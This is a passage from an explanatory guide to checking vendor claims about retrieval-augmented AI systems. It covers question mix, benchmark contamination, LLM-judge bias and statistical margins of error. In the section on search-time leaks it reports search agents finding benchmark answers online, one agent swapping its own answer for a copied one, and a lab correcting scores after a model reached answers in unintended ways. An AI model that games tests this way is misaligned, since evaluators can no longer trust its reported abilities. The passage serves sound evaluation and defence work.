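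These results are compatible because distracting passages are common, but models often answer correctly despite them. Since the Bloomberg questions were about facts in Wikipedia, models could often check a passage against what they had learned in training. They would be less able to do this with a company's internal documents.

### Match the test to your own questions

A buyer can adjust a published result if the vendor reports it separately for each type of question. If type *i* makes up a share *s*ᵢ of the buyer's questions and the system's accuracy on that type is *a*ᵢ, then

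expected accuracy = *s*₁*a*₁ + *s*₂*a*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*a*ₙ.

The MultiHop-RAG scores show how much this can matter. They imply that about 12% of the test questions were unanswerable. In the table below, that share varies, but the other question types stay in the same proportions to one another.

| Share of unanswerable questions | Ordinary RAG | HippoRAG2 | Global search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 68.2% | **70.4%** |
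| 12%, as in the test | 67.0% | **70.3%** | 64.4% |
| One-third | **74.1%** | 74.0% | 53.4% |

Each design comes first in one row, though ordinary RAG's lead in the last row is negligible. A vendor of global search could truthfully advertise a 7-point advantage over ordinary RAG by leaving out the unanswerable questions. But a help desk whose customers often ask about things the manuals do not cover would get much worse answers from global search.

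A company can estimate what share of its own questions falls into each type by sorting a random sample from its search logs or support tickets. Sampling only complaints would again favor questions that a past system failed to answer well. Four kinds of question deserve attention because a standard test may contain few of them.

The first thing to check is whether the test included questions that the documents can't answer, since any incomplete corpus will leave some questions unanswered. These should look like the questions that the documents do answer. For a software manual, a question about a feature that only a competitor offers is a realistic test, while a question about the weather is too easy.

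Some test questions, including some in CRAG, have false premises. For example, a customer might ask why the price of a plan rose in March when it didn't rise. The retriever will probably find pages about the plan's price, and the model may use them to invent a reason. The best reply corrects the mistake, so the test's instructions should specify whether a plain "I don't know" also counts as correct.

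Public tests are less likely to include outdated documents, because a Wikipedia corpus usually has one version of each article. A company may have a travel policy from 2024 with a meal allowance of $50 and another from 2026 with $65. The two passages are almost identical, so the retriever may return either or both. A test can't reveal this error if its corpus contains only the current policy, for example because the vendor removed outdated documents before testing.

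A public test can underestimate how much retrieval helps with rare topics. A system that gains little accuracy on well-known facts might gain much more on a company's internal procedures, which no model was trained on. The medical tests showed a similar contrast between exam questions and questions about research papers.

A random sample will contain few questions of an uncommon type. If 5% of questions have a false premise, a sample of 200 will include only about 10. The company can write 50 more and test them separately, as long as false-premise questions count for 5% of the overall score. If the system fails on 40% of these questions, they add 2 percentage points to the overall error rate.

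## Check whether the answers had leaked

Even well-chosen questions give a misleading result if a system already has the answers. This can happen in three ways:

- In training contamination, the language model's training data included test questions or answers.
- The developers of a retriever may have trained it on the test collection, or on very similar questions and documents.
- In search-time contamination, the system finds the test question with its answer online while it is taking the test.

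Leaked answers can shrink a reported gain as well as inflate it. Suppose a model answers 60% of a test's questions correctly without retrieval and 80% with it. If its training data had included a random fifth of the questions, it might get all of those right either way. Its score would then be 68% without retrieval and 84% with it, so the gain would shrink from 20 points to 16. The relative reduction in errors would still be 50%, because the memorized questions produce no errors with or without retrieval.

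The effect reverses if only the newer of two models has memorized the answers. The older model without retrieval would still score 60%, and the gain would appear to be 24 points. The vendor compared an older model with a product built on a newer one, so memorized answers could have inflated its result if the 250 questions were public.

| What leaked | Effect on the measured gain |
|---|---|
| Test questions, to a model used on both sides | Absolute gain looks too small |
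| Test questions, to the newer model only | Too large |
| The test collection, to the new system's retriever | Too large |
| Answers online, to the system with search | Too large |

### Test questions in the training data

A correct answer alone does not show whether a model memorized it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a stricter check on four open base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants). The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with its options or context and the reference answer, and none of this was in the prompt.

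Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none of it. The researchers counted every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points. These drops overstate the effect of the detected leaks, because a model would have answered some of those questions correctly anyway.

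The results were more reassuring for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that researchers often use to test retrieval, because no model reproduced more than 0.3% of it. However, a model may have memorized an answer even if it can't reproduce the question word for word, so this check can miss leaks.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that suggests how much memorization can raise scores. The researchers trained one copy of a small Qwen model on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six maths and science tests. The second copy averaged 53.3% on those tests, compared with 42.5% for the first. Training on 1.2 million clean examples produced 61.2%, so the leak raised the average by more than half as much as the far larger training set did. The effect could be larger or smaller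 for the factual questions used to test retrieval.

### Answers that agents find online

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, measured how often search agents come across the answers to a test. They ran three of Perplexity's agents on three public tests and checked the search logs for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets.

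The agents retrieved such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions by experts in many fields. The rate was about 1% for SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, then found a different one in a copy of HLE and gave that instead.

The agents were more accurate on the leaked HLE questions than on the others, but those questions might have been easier. The Scale AI team therefore reran the same questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which is strong evidence that the copies there had helped. The team does not say whether the fall is relative or in percentage points, but it is probably in points because the team's chart shows differences in accuracy.

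The effect on the whole test is much smaller:

inflation = share of questions leaked × fall in accuracy on those questions.

A leak that affects 3% of questions and raises accuracy on them by 15 points inflates the overall score by 0.45 points. That could change the order of two systems with almost equal scores. But it is far smaller than the gain from search for Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, whose HLE score roughly tripled when search was on.

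The 0.45-point figure covers only Hugging Face, and the team's check recognized a copy only if its web address contained the test's name. To look for other leaks, the team limited the agents to pages from before each test's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search but well above those without search. The drop may be due partly to leaks on other sites and partly to the loss of useful newer pages. GPQA scores barely changed under any condition, which suggests the agents could answer most of its questions without search.

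Leak rates also depend on the agent. Search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages in the same study, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews. Answers could still leak from other sources. Anthropic later corrected the BrowseComp scores in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check found more cases of the model reaching answers in unintended ways.

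In the multi-agent version, the check flagged 11 of the test's 1,266 questions. Anthropic blocked the sources and reran those questions, and the agents still answered eight correctly, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as wrong would have lowered it by almost 0.9 points. Rerunning leaked questions therefore gives a fairer estimate than removing credit for them.

### Medical exams

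Leaks are more common when students and teachers have copied the questions onto many websites. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, gave 6,803 medical and scientific questions from six tests to Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches they could inspect. They looked for three types of leak:

- **Metadata:** the search results include an address that suggests a test or exam site. The researchers matched addresses against a list of sites and keywords.
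- **Question context:** a page contains the question's wording or source material, but not the answer. The researchers measured the longest stretch of text that the page shared with the question.
- **Explicit answer:** a page contains both the question and the correct answer. A language model judged whether it did.

People checked the judge on 160 questions from Medbullets, one of the tests. Every leak it flagged was real, but it missed about one leak in six.

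The table combines the published results for all questions whose answers the agent found.

| Test | Answers found | Accuracy on those | Whole test, no search | Whole test, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 | 95% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 42 of 544 | 98% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 9 of 298 | 89% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 | 97% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
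| HLE, biology and chemistry | 3 of 149 | 100% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 | 74% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

The agent could find nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA answers online. When it found the answer, its accuracy was about 95% or higher on four tests but lower on MedXpertQA and Medbullets, although Wang and colleagues write that it exceeds 95% however hard the test is. Some sites listed the answer options in a different order, which could mislead the agent at first.

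The researchers also report that leaks inflated performance by up to 4%. This figure appears to come from the HLE questions, on which the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on those with no leak of any type. But the agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions, so those answers added at most 2 points to its score. For most of the other questions in the leaked group, the only sign of a leak was a web address containing a suspicious keyword, and the list of keywords included words as common as "test" and "question".

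Wang and colleagues assume that questions with and without leaks are equally hard, which may not be true. An agent that struggles with a question may search for longer and so have more chances to find a leak. On MedMCQA, the agent correctly answered 95% of the questions with leaked answers and about 85% of the rest. If the two groups are equally hard, the leaks raised its score by about 2.5 points.

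But the agent was right on only 62% of the 115 MedMCQA questions for which it found the question's text without the answer. If the questions with leaked answers were as hard as these, the leaks added about 8 points. Even by this larger estimate, almost half of the 14.9-point gain from search did not come from leaks. A rerun with the leaking pages blocked, like the one by Scale AI, would be more reliable than either estimate.

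A high leak rate can inflate accuracy only slightly when the system already scores well without search. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could have raised its score only slightly.

Restricting search to trusted sources does not necessarily prevent leaks either. Valyu Deep Research, which searches curated collections, found none of the answers to the same MedQA questions. But it had leaks on most of 100 questions from PubMedQA, which are based on abstracts in the PubMed database. Finding the source abstract is a shortcut if the test is meant to measure reasoning, but it is what a search tool should do for a doctor who wants to know what the research found.

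### What the model knew before searching

A search agent can also get a question right because its model learned the answer in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested for this on BrowseComp by turning off all tools. Each model had four tries at each question, and a question counted as solved if any try was right. The best model without tools, MiniMax M2.5, solved 44.5% of the questions.

Four tries give a model more chances to guess. If MiniMax had been equally likely to solve every question, 44.5% after four tries would correspond to about 14% on a single try. Its real single-try accuracy is between 14% and 44.5%, depending on how often it solved the same questions on each try. This makes the closed-book score less striking, but it is still high for a test meant to require long searches.

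Search brought large gains even so. The comparison below also counts the best of four tries, with and without tools.

| | Without tools | With tools | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 73.0% | 28.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4% | 69.8% | 49.4 points |

MiniMax had the higher final score, but search improved DeepSeek's score far more. A buyer who saw only the final scores might pick MiniMax, which relies more on knowledge from training and would be a poor choice for searching unfamiliar documents.

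The researchers then deleted every document that supported the correct answers from BrowseComp-Plus, the version with a fixed corpus. The models could still search, but only among irrelevant and misleading documents. Their average score after four tries was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when they answered without tools.

The researchers conclude that agents use search largely to confirm their own guesses, and abandon correct guesses when they find no support. Their analysis of the search logs is consistent with this, since in more than half of the searches, the key information had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document.

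However, different instructions may explain part of the fall from 26.1% to 6.2%. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best guess when uncertain, while the usual search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that abandons a guess after finding no evidence may be following its instructions. The low score is also weak evidence about ordinary use, where at least some supporting documents are usually available.

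To test search on facts the models were unlikely to know, the researchers wrote 335 new questions. Each depended on an obscure fact from the 90 days before they built the test, such as a newly disclosed software flaw or a little-known film. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, averaged over four tries.

The researchers describe this as a fall of 25 to 40 points from BrowseComp, but their published scores give falls of 14 to 36 points, averaging about 29. The new questions seem no harder in themselves, because people using web search solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions. Still, all the models used the same search service, which may have covered recent and obscure pages poorly.

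The same results are strong evidence that search works. GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% with search and less than 2% without it, a gain of more than 41 points. Some models also ranked differently on the new questions. DeepSeek v3.2 came sixth on them, after coming last of the 11 on BrowseComp.

*LiveBrowseComp* distinguishes this reliance on existing knowledge from contamination. A model can work out an answer using facts it learned from thousands of ordinary web pages, even if its developers removed every copy of the test from the training data. Checks for copied test questions cannot detect this, and each new generation of models is likely to know more of the answers.

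The distinction also matters to customers, because broad knowledge of public facts helps answer new questions about them, whereas a memorized answer helps only with the original question.

### Retrievers trained for the test

Many developers train embedding retrievers on pairs of questions and relevant passages from the same sources as the public tests. *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* (2025) reports that the training data of three popular retriever families, BGE, GTE and Arctic, appears to overlap heavily with parts of BEIR, a standard collection of retrieval tests. For example, GTE's training data includes duplicate questions from Stack Exchange, and one BEIR test measures how well retrievers find such duplicates.

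This usually doesn't mean training on the answers. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) explains that developers mostly use the part of a dataset set aside for training, not the test's labels showing which documents are correct. The retriever has still been trained on the same kind of task and text, so it may do very well on similar questions and less well on a company's contracts or repair manuals. Test data can also enter a retriever's training by accident, because many recent retrievers are trained on very large collections of web pages.

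An embedding retriever's lead over BM25 on a public test therefore deserves some caution, since BM25 cannot benefit from this kind of practice.

One response to leaked answers is to test on private data. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) presented a benchmark for retrievers that combines public datasets with private ones that only its maintainers can run. If a retriever does much worse on the private sets, it may have been fitted too closely to the public ones. Hugging Face reported that some models already showed a notable drop, though it did not name them in the announcement.

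Such a drop does not prove overfitting, because the private sets differ in other ways. More than half of them are in German, French or Japanese, compared with about a fifth of the public ones, so a retriever built for English would probably score lower on them whatever its training data. A more informative test is whether one retriever drops much further than others that support the same languages.

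Keeping the labels private also does not guarantee that the text is new to a retriever. Hugging Face's descriptions show that some of the private sets reuse older public datasets, including TAT-QA, a collection of questions about financial reports, so a retriever may have trained on the original version.

At the end of November 2026, readers could not make the comparison on the official leaderboard. MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page carried a notice that the maintainers had temporarily removed the column of private scores. MTEB also changed the leaderboard's code to base the ranking on the public tasks alone. A high rank is therefore not evidence that a retriever did well on private data.

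### Query expansion and remembered evidence

Memorized knowledge can also improve a retriever's score indirectly. In query expansion, a language model writes an imaginary passage that might answer the question, and the software uses it to search for real ones. The imaginary passage may contain mistakes, but it can supply words and ideas that the question lacks.

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, asked whether these passages are really imaginary. They tested two methods on sets of claims to be checked against evidence. Query2doc joins the passage to five copies of the claim and searches with BM25. HyDE searches with the average of the claim and passage embeddings.

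Query2doc and HyDE both improved retrieval on all three sets of claims and with all seven language models in the study. The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each generated passage contained a sentence that matched the reference evidence in meaning. Many passages did, including those written by GPT-4o-mini for the FEVER set, whose evidence comes from Wikipedia. Those passages contained a matching sentence for 76% of claims with Query2doc and 84% with HyDE.

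The table shows how much of the evidence appeared in the first five results when GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages. The evidence for the other set, SciFact, comes from the abstracts of scientific papers.

| | Plain retriever | With expansion | Passage matched the evidence | Passage did not match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, Query2doc | 31.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% | 23.8% |
| FEVER, HyDE | 26.8% | 37.3% | 40.0% | 23.4% |
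| SciFact, Query2doc | 51.2% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| SciFact, HyDE | 55.1% | 61.2% | 68.4% | 50.8% |

When the passage did not match the evidence, retrieval was worse than the plain retriever's average. Yoon and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods may work mainly because the model already knows the evidence, and that they may help less with new or specialized topics.

The plain retriever's score covers all the claims, but those whose evidence the model had not learned may be harder for any retriever. A fairer comparison would test the plain retriever on those claims alone, and it might show that expansion still helps there. Until someone does that, a company should measure expansion on its own files rather than rely on a gain measured on Wikipedia.

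### How to check a claim for leaks

A reader can first check the model's closed-book score, which is its score on the same questions without retrieval. If that score is high, the test has little room to show what retrieval adds. To find out whether the model memorized the test or knows the subject, a tester can write new questions of equal difficulty on the same topics. Memorized answers will not help with the new questions, but broad knowledge should.

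For a system with web search, the best evidence is in the search logs. They should list the pages the system opened as well as those it cited, since it may copy an answer from one page and cite another. A tester can search the text of those pages for long stretches of each question, then read the matches to see whether they include the answer, since a suspicious address is not enough to show a leak.

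Suppose the logs show that the vendor's product opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 15 of the 250 questions, and that it got all 15 right. The tester blocks those pages and runs the 15 questions again. The product now answers nine correctly and six incorrectly.

| | Wrong answers | Reduction from the older model's 50 |
|---|---|---|
| As advertised | 20 | 60% |
| Leaked questions run again with the pages blocked | 26 | 48% |
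| All leaked questions counted as wrong | 35 | 30% |

The best estimate is 48%, and 30% remains under the worst-case assumption. Correct answers fall from 200 to 194, only four more than the older model gave. A reader who knows how many questions leaked can calculate the worst-case figure even if the vendor won't share its logs or repeat the test.

Vendors should also report which sites they blocked during the test, and the scores with and without the block. Blocking Hugging Face alone is not enough, because copies of test questions also appear in papers, forums and flashcards. Some datasets include a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find and remove copies from training data. The Scale AI team found that people who reposted HLE and GPQA had sometimes removed the string. A company that tests a system on its own files should likewise make sure the retriever cannot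 reach the spreadsheet with the test answers.

It also helps to check when the questions were published, because a model may have memorized any that appeared before its training ended. Questions about later events avoid this problem, but only until developers train the next model. They also favour retrieval, since a model without it has almost no chance of knowing the answers. A 40-point gain on questions about last month's events is a good guide for a newsroom, but the gain will probably be smaller for customers who mostly ask about older, well-known facts.

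## Check the grading and the margin of error

The vendor's 60% comes from two counts of wrong answers, 50 and 20. The person or program that graded the answers may have made mistakes. A different set of 250 similar questions would also have given somewhat different counts. Either problem can create an apparent gain or hide a real one.

### How language models grade answers

Human grading is slow and expensive, so testers often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads an answer along with grading instructions and returns a grade. There are three common methods:

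- The judge compares the answer with a reference answer, as in SimpleQA. This measures correctness.
- The judge compares each sentence with the source it cites. This measures support.
- The judge reads two systems' answers to the same question and chooses the better one. The result is a win rate, the share of questions on which the judge prefers one system.

The third method needs no reference answers, so it is convenient for broad questions with no single right answer. But a win rate does not measure how many errors a system makes. The judge may prefer the fuller of two true answers, and it may have to pick a winner even when both are false, so a system can win 70% of its comparisons without making fewer mistakes.

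Trained graders agree fairly well when they have a reference answer. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of LLM judges, three experts each graded 1,994 RAG answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. Their agreement was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### The GraphRAG re-evaluation

Developers of graph-based retrieval, which suits some kinds of question better than others, have often reported their gains as win rates. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, examined how they had obtained those figures and then repeated the comparisons with a different procedure. They tested three graph-based systems against simple retrieval:

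- Microsoft's GraphRAG, which retrieves summaries of related groups of items
- LightRAG, which extracts keywords from the question and retrieves matching items from the graph, along with their immediate neighbours
- FastGraphRAG, which ranks the items it finds with PageRank, an algorithm originally designed for web pages

The first problem was how the earlier evaluations produced their questions. Software took the beginning and end of each document as a summary, and a language model wrote questions from the summaries alone. When Zeng and colleagues applied this method to the first Harry Potter novel, one question was about how to predict box office success and another was about how J. K. Rowling's style differs from Rick Riordan's, neither of which the novel can answer. More than half of the items named in the questions were minor characters from the opening pages, such as Mr. Dursley. Questions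 like these reveal little about a retriever's value, because the answers barely depend on the documents.

The judge's choices also depended on things other than quality. To show this, the researchers ran LightRAG twice on the same questions and had a judge compare the two sets of answers. Since both sets came from the same system, neither should have had a clear advantage.

The judge tended to pick whichever answer came first, and swapping the order changed win rates by over 30%. It also favored longer answers. With the order effect removed, a difference of 25 tokens between answers of about 200 tokens could produce a gap of over 50% in win rates, even when the main content was similar. Adding meaningless words sometimes helped an answer win.

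The third bias was inconsistency. The researchers compared FastGraphRAG with simple retrieval five times on the same questions, after correcting for order and length. Each system won two trials, and they tied in one. A developer who ran only one trial could have reported a win for either system or a tie.

Together, these effects can produce a large false gain. Under the older procedure, GPT-4o-mini preferred one set of LightRAG's answers to another by 90% to 10%, and the winning answers were longer and always came first. Four other language models made the same mistake, so a different judge would not have solved the problem.

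Zeng and colleagues made five main changes:

- They wrote new questions by sampling items, relationships or larger parts of a knowledge graph, and giving these to a language model along with the original text.
- The judge scored each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged the scores.
- The system with the shorter answer wrote it again at the length of the longer one. If the lengths still differed by more than 10 words, a model padded the shorter answer without changing its meaning. This worked for 85% of pairs, and the researchers discarded the rest.
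- They ran 25 complete trials, with new answers each time, and reported the median and spread.
- They allowed ties.

Forty readers rated a sample of the questions from 1 to 5 for how well they could be answered from the novel. The new questions averaged 4.4 and the old ones 2.9. The new procedure also gave about equal scores when it compared LightRAG with itself, a test the old procedure had failed.

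In the most striking comparison, LightRAG beat simple retrieval by 72% to 28% under the old procedure but lost slightly under the new one. On a collection of agricultural textbooks, its win rate against simple retrieval fell from the 66.7% its developers had reported to 39.1%. Part of that drop comes from allowing ties, which accounted for more than 20% of the questions in most comparisons.

The other two graph-based systems, FastGraphRAG and Microsoft's, still ranked first and second overall, followed by simple retrieval and then LightRAG. But apart from wins over LightRAG, every lead was under 8 percentage points, counting wins minus losses as a share of all questions. Graph-based systems tended to do relatively better on larger collections. The re-evaluation therefore supports a modest advantage for some graph-based designs, but not the large one that the LightRAG paper claimed.

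Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may be far from perfect. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the answers, and no one checked the final rankings against human preferences. Rewriting answers to equal length removes length bias, but customers see the original answers, and a longer one may be better because it covers more. All 25 trials used the same 150 questions, so repeating them reduces the effect of random variation in the answers and grades, but not the effect of an unlucky choice of questions.

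A second study found signs that length affects the result. Chacón Sartori and García (2026), in *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared methods of choosing passages under the same limits on retrieved text and answer length. On computer science questions, their new method won 57.4% of comparisons against taking the best matches. When the two answers were within 200 characters of each other, it won exactly 50%. On materials science questions, the win rate fell only from 58.9% to 56.1%, so length explained less of that lead.

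### How often judges agree with people

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of support grading. It compared GPT-4o with trained human assessors on answers from 45 systems. Each judge read a sentence and the first passage it cited, then graded the support as full, partial or none. On 22 topics, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's grades.

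| Support | Human assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| None | 34.7% | 18.0% |

The two gave the same grade to 56% of the 6,742 sentences. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, and a common measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If both judges had assigned these grades at random, in the proportions shown, they would have agreed on about 34% of the sentences. Kappa is therefore about 0.33, well below perfect agreement. GPT-4o was also more lenient than the assessors. Counting partial support as half, its grades averaged 64% support, compared with 53% for theirs.

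On 14 other topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. This is weaker evidence that GPT-4o was right, because people may accept a suggested grade too easily.

The human grades were not always right either. Another person re-examined 537 of the disagreements and, in those from the first group of topics, sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time, though a single reviewer cannot settle which is more accurate. In one case, the assessor marked a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated as unsupported, even though the passage gave both ages. In another, an assessor marked a claim about Swift and Harry Styles as fully supported when the passage did not contain it. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o made different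 mistakes, such as overlooking an unsupported detail at the end of a sentence.

Despite these disagreements, GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the 45 systems in a similar order. Their rank correlation was above 0.79, which means they agreed on the order of roughly nine out of ten pairs of systems. A judge can therefore be useful for comparing systems even if its percentages are wrong, although it may get the order wrong when two systems are close.

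*GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a test based on intelligence reports, compared GPT-5.4 as a judge with three expert analysts who rated answers on six qualities. GPT-5.4 gave the same rating as two of the analysts 80% and 75% of the time, and matched the third, who was stricter, 63% of the time. The analysts agreed with each other about as often. For overall quality, the highest rank correlation between GPT-5.4 and an analyst was only 0.43, and the highest between two analysts was 0.42. On such questions, a better judge may not raise agreement much because the experts disagree with each other.

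A good judge can have a low kappa. In *ragR* (2026), which describes software for testing RAG systems, two people checked whether retrieved text supported 30 statements. One marked all 30 as supported and the other marked 29. They agreed on 97% of the statements, but kappa was 0 because two people who mark nearly everything as supported would agree that often by chance. A vendor should report the full table of agreements and disagreements as well as kappa.

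Regrading with a second model is a useful check, but it doesn't replace human graders. Chacón Sartori and García regraded six comparisons with a model from another company. The two judges agreed on 77% to 87% of the pairs and chose the same overall winner in all six comparisons. But models can share the same mistakes. When Thakur and colleagues gave the disputed TREC sentences to a large Llama model, its judgments matched GPT-4o's much more often than the human assessors'.

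### How judge errors change a gain

Suppose an older system gives wrong answers 10% of the time and a newer one 5%. A judge catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5% of good ones. With 2,000 answers from each system, the expected counts are:

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong answers that the judge catches | 160 | 80 |
| Good answers that it flags by mistake | 90 | 95 |
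| Total flagged | 250 (12.5%) | 175 (8.75%) |

The newer system makes 50% fewer errors, but the test shows a reduction of only 30%. The absolute gain shrinks less, from 5 points to 3.75. Most of the distortion comes from correct answers graded as errors. Their number stays about the same while real errors become rarer, so they make up more than half of the newer system's apparent errors.

If *e* is the true error rate, *s* the share of wrong answers that the judge catches and *f* the share of good answers it flags, then

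measured rate = *se* + *f*(1 − *e*).

A tester who knows *s* and *f* can reverse the calculation:

*e* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

For the newer system, this gives (8.75% − 5%) / 75%, or 5%, as it should.

The same correction can make a vendor's result look better. If this judge had graded the 250 questions in the invented test, with refusals counted as good answers, the measured error rates of 20% and 8% would correspond to true rates of 20% and 4%. The vendor's product would have cut errors by 80%, not 60%.

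Judge error can also make a system look more accurate when it isn't. Suppose two systems are each wrong 10% of the time, and the judge marks 5% of each system's correct answers as wrong. The judge catches 80% of the older system's errors but only 60% of the newer system's, because the newer system's answers are longer and sound more convincing. The measured error rates would be 12.5% and 10.5%, an apparent reduction of 16%. A tester therefore needs to measure the judge's accuracy separately for each system.

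To do this, people can grade a random sample of the answers without knowing which system wrote them or what the judge decided. The sample has to include answers the judge passed, to catch the errors the judge missed. It also has to be fairly large. In the example with rates of 12.5% and 8.75%, if people estimated from a small sample that the judge flags 4% of good answers instead of 5%, the corrected reduction would be 44% instead of 50%.

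### The margin of error on one test

Now suppose that people graded the 250 answers in the invented test and made no mistakes. The result still depends on which 250 questions the vendor happened to ask. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* questions, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate the system would have on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the measured rate gives a 95% confidence interval. If a tester repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

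| System | Error rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model without retrieval | 20% | 2.5 points | 15.0% to 25.0% |
| Current model with simple retrieval | 11.2% | 2.0 points | 7.3% to 15.1% |
| The vendor's product | 8% | 1.7 points | 4.6% to 11.4% |

The overlap between the last two intervals does not show whether the systems really differ. Both answered the same questions, some of which are hard for any system. Comparing their results question by question removes much of the variation caused by question difficulty.

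| | Product wrong | Product not wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval wrong | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Simple retrieval not wrong | 6 | 216 | 222 |
| Total | 20 | 230 | 250 |

Only 20 questions separate the two systems. Simple retrieval alone got 14 of them wrong, and the product alone got 6 wrong. If *b* and *c* are those two numbers,

gain = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*.

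The gain is 8 / 250, or 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The 95% interval, about −0.3 to 6.7 points, includes zero, so the test does not rule out that the product is no better than simple retrieval. If the two were equally good, the 20 questions that only one of them answered correctly would split 14 to 6 or more unevenly about 12% of the time.

The best estimate is still a gain of 3.2 points, and the true gain could be twice as large, so the test doesn't show that the product is useless either. Treating the two sets of answers as if they came from different questions would have given a much wider interval, from −2.0 to 8.4 points.

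The evidence for a gain over the older model is much stronger. The vendor did not publish question-by-question results for that comparison, but the totals of 50 and 20 wrong answers are enough to calculate the widest possible 95% interval. That interval, which assumes the two systems never failed on the same question, runs from 5.6 to 18.4 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the 60% reduction in wrong answers, though it could explain the 29% reduction relative to simple retrieval.

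Published studies increasingly report paired tests of this kind. *Only Ask What You Don't Know* (2026) compares a multi-step retrieval method with its closest competitor on three measures. The method gave 5.7 percentage points more exact matches with the reference answers, with a p-value below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the systems were really equal. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. On another measure, the method led by 0.06 points with a p-value of 0.48, so there was no sign of a real difference.

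### How many questions are enough

The margin of error for a single error rate is at most about 1 / √*n*, where *n* is the number of test questions. That is up to about 10 percentage points either way for 100 questions, 5 points for 400, and 1 point for 10,000. The margin is smaller when errors are rare.

A comparison of two systems on the same questions needs a different rule. Let *d* be the gain to detect and *D* the share of questions that only one of the systems gets wrong, both written as fractions. The test needs about

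*n* = 8*D* / *d*²

questions. With this many, a real gain of that size has about an 80% chance of producing a 95% interval that excludes zero.

In the invented test, the systems differed on 20 of 250 questions, so *D* is 0.08.

| Gain to detect | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 260 |
| 3.2 points | about 625 |
| 2 points | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 6,400 |

The vendor's 250 questions were about enough to detect a 5-point gain. Detecting a gain half that size takes four times as many questions. Someone who doesn't know *D* when planning a test can estimate it by first running both systems on 50 or 100 questions, or use the sum of the two expected error rates as a cautious upper limit.

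### Questions that come in groups

These formulas assume that every question gives independent information, but test questions often come in groups that share a document or topic. If a system misreads one manual, it may get every question about that manual wrong, so ten questions about one manual provide less information than ten questions about ten different manuals.

If each group has *m* questions and the results within a group have correlation *r*, the number of questions is effectively

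*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

Suppose the vendor wrote ten questions about each of 25 manuals, and the differences between the systems' scores on each question had a correlation of 0.1 within each manual. The 250 questions would then provide only about as much information as 132 independent ones. The interval for the gain over simple retrieval, originally −0.3 to 6.7 points, would widen to −1.6 to 8.0 points.

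Chacón Sartori and García show how this can change a published conclusion. They used 400 questions about how findings from different research areas compare, with 20 questions for each of ten topic combinations in computer science and ten in materials science. They compared their new method of choosing passages with one that took the best matches in order and another that was also designed to avoid repetition.

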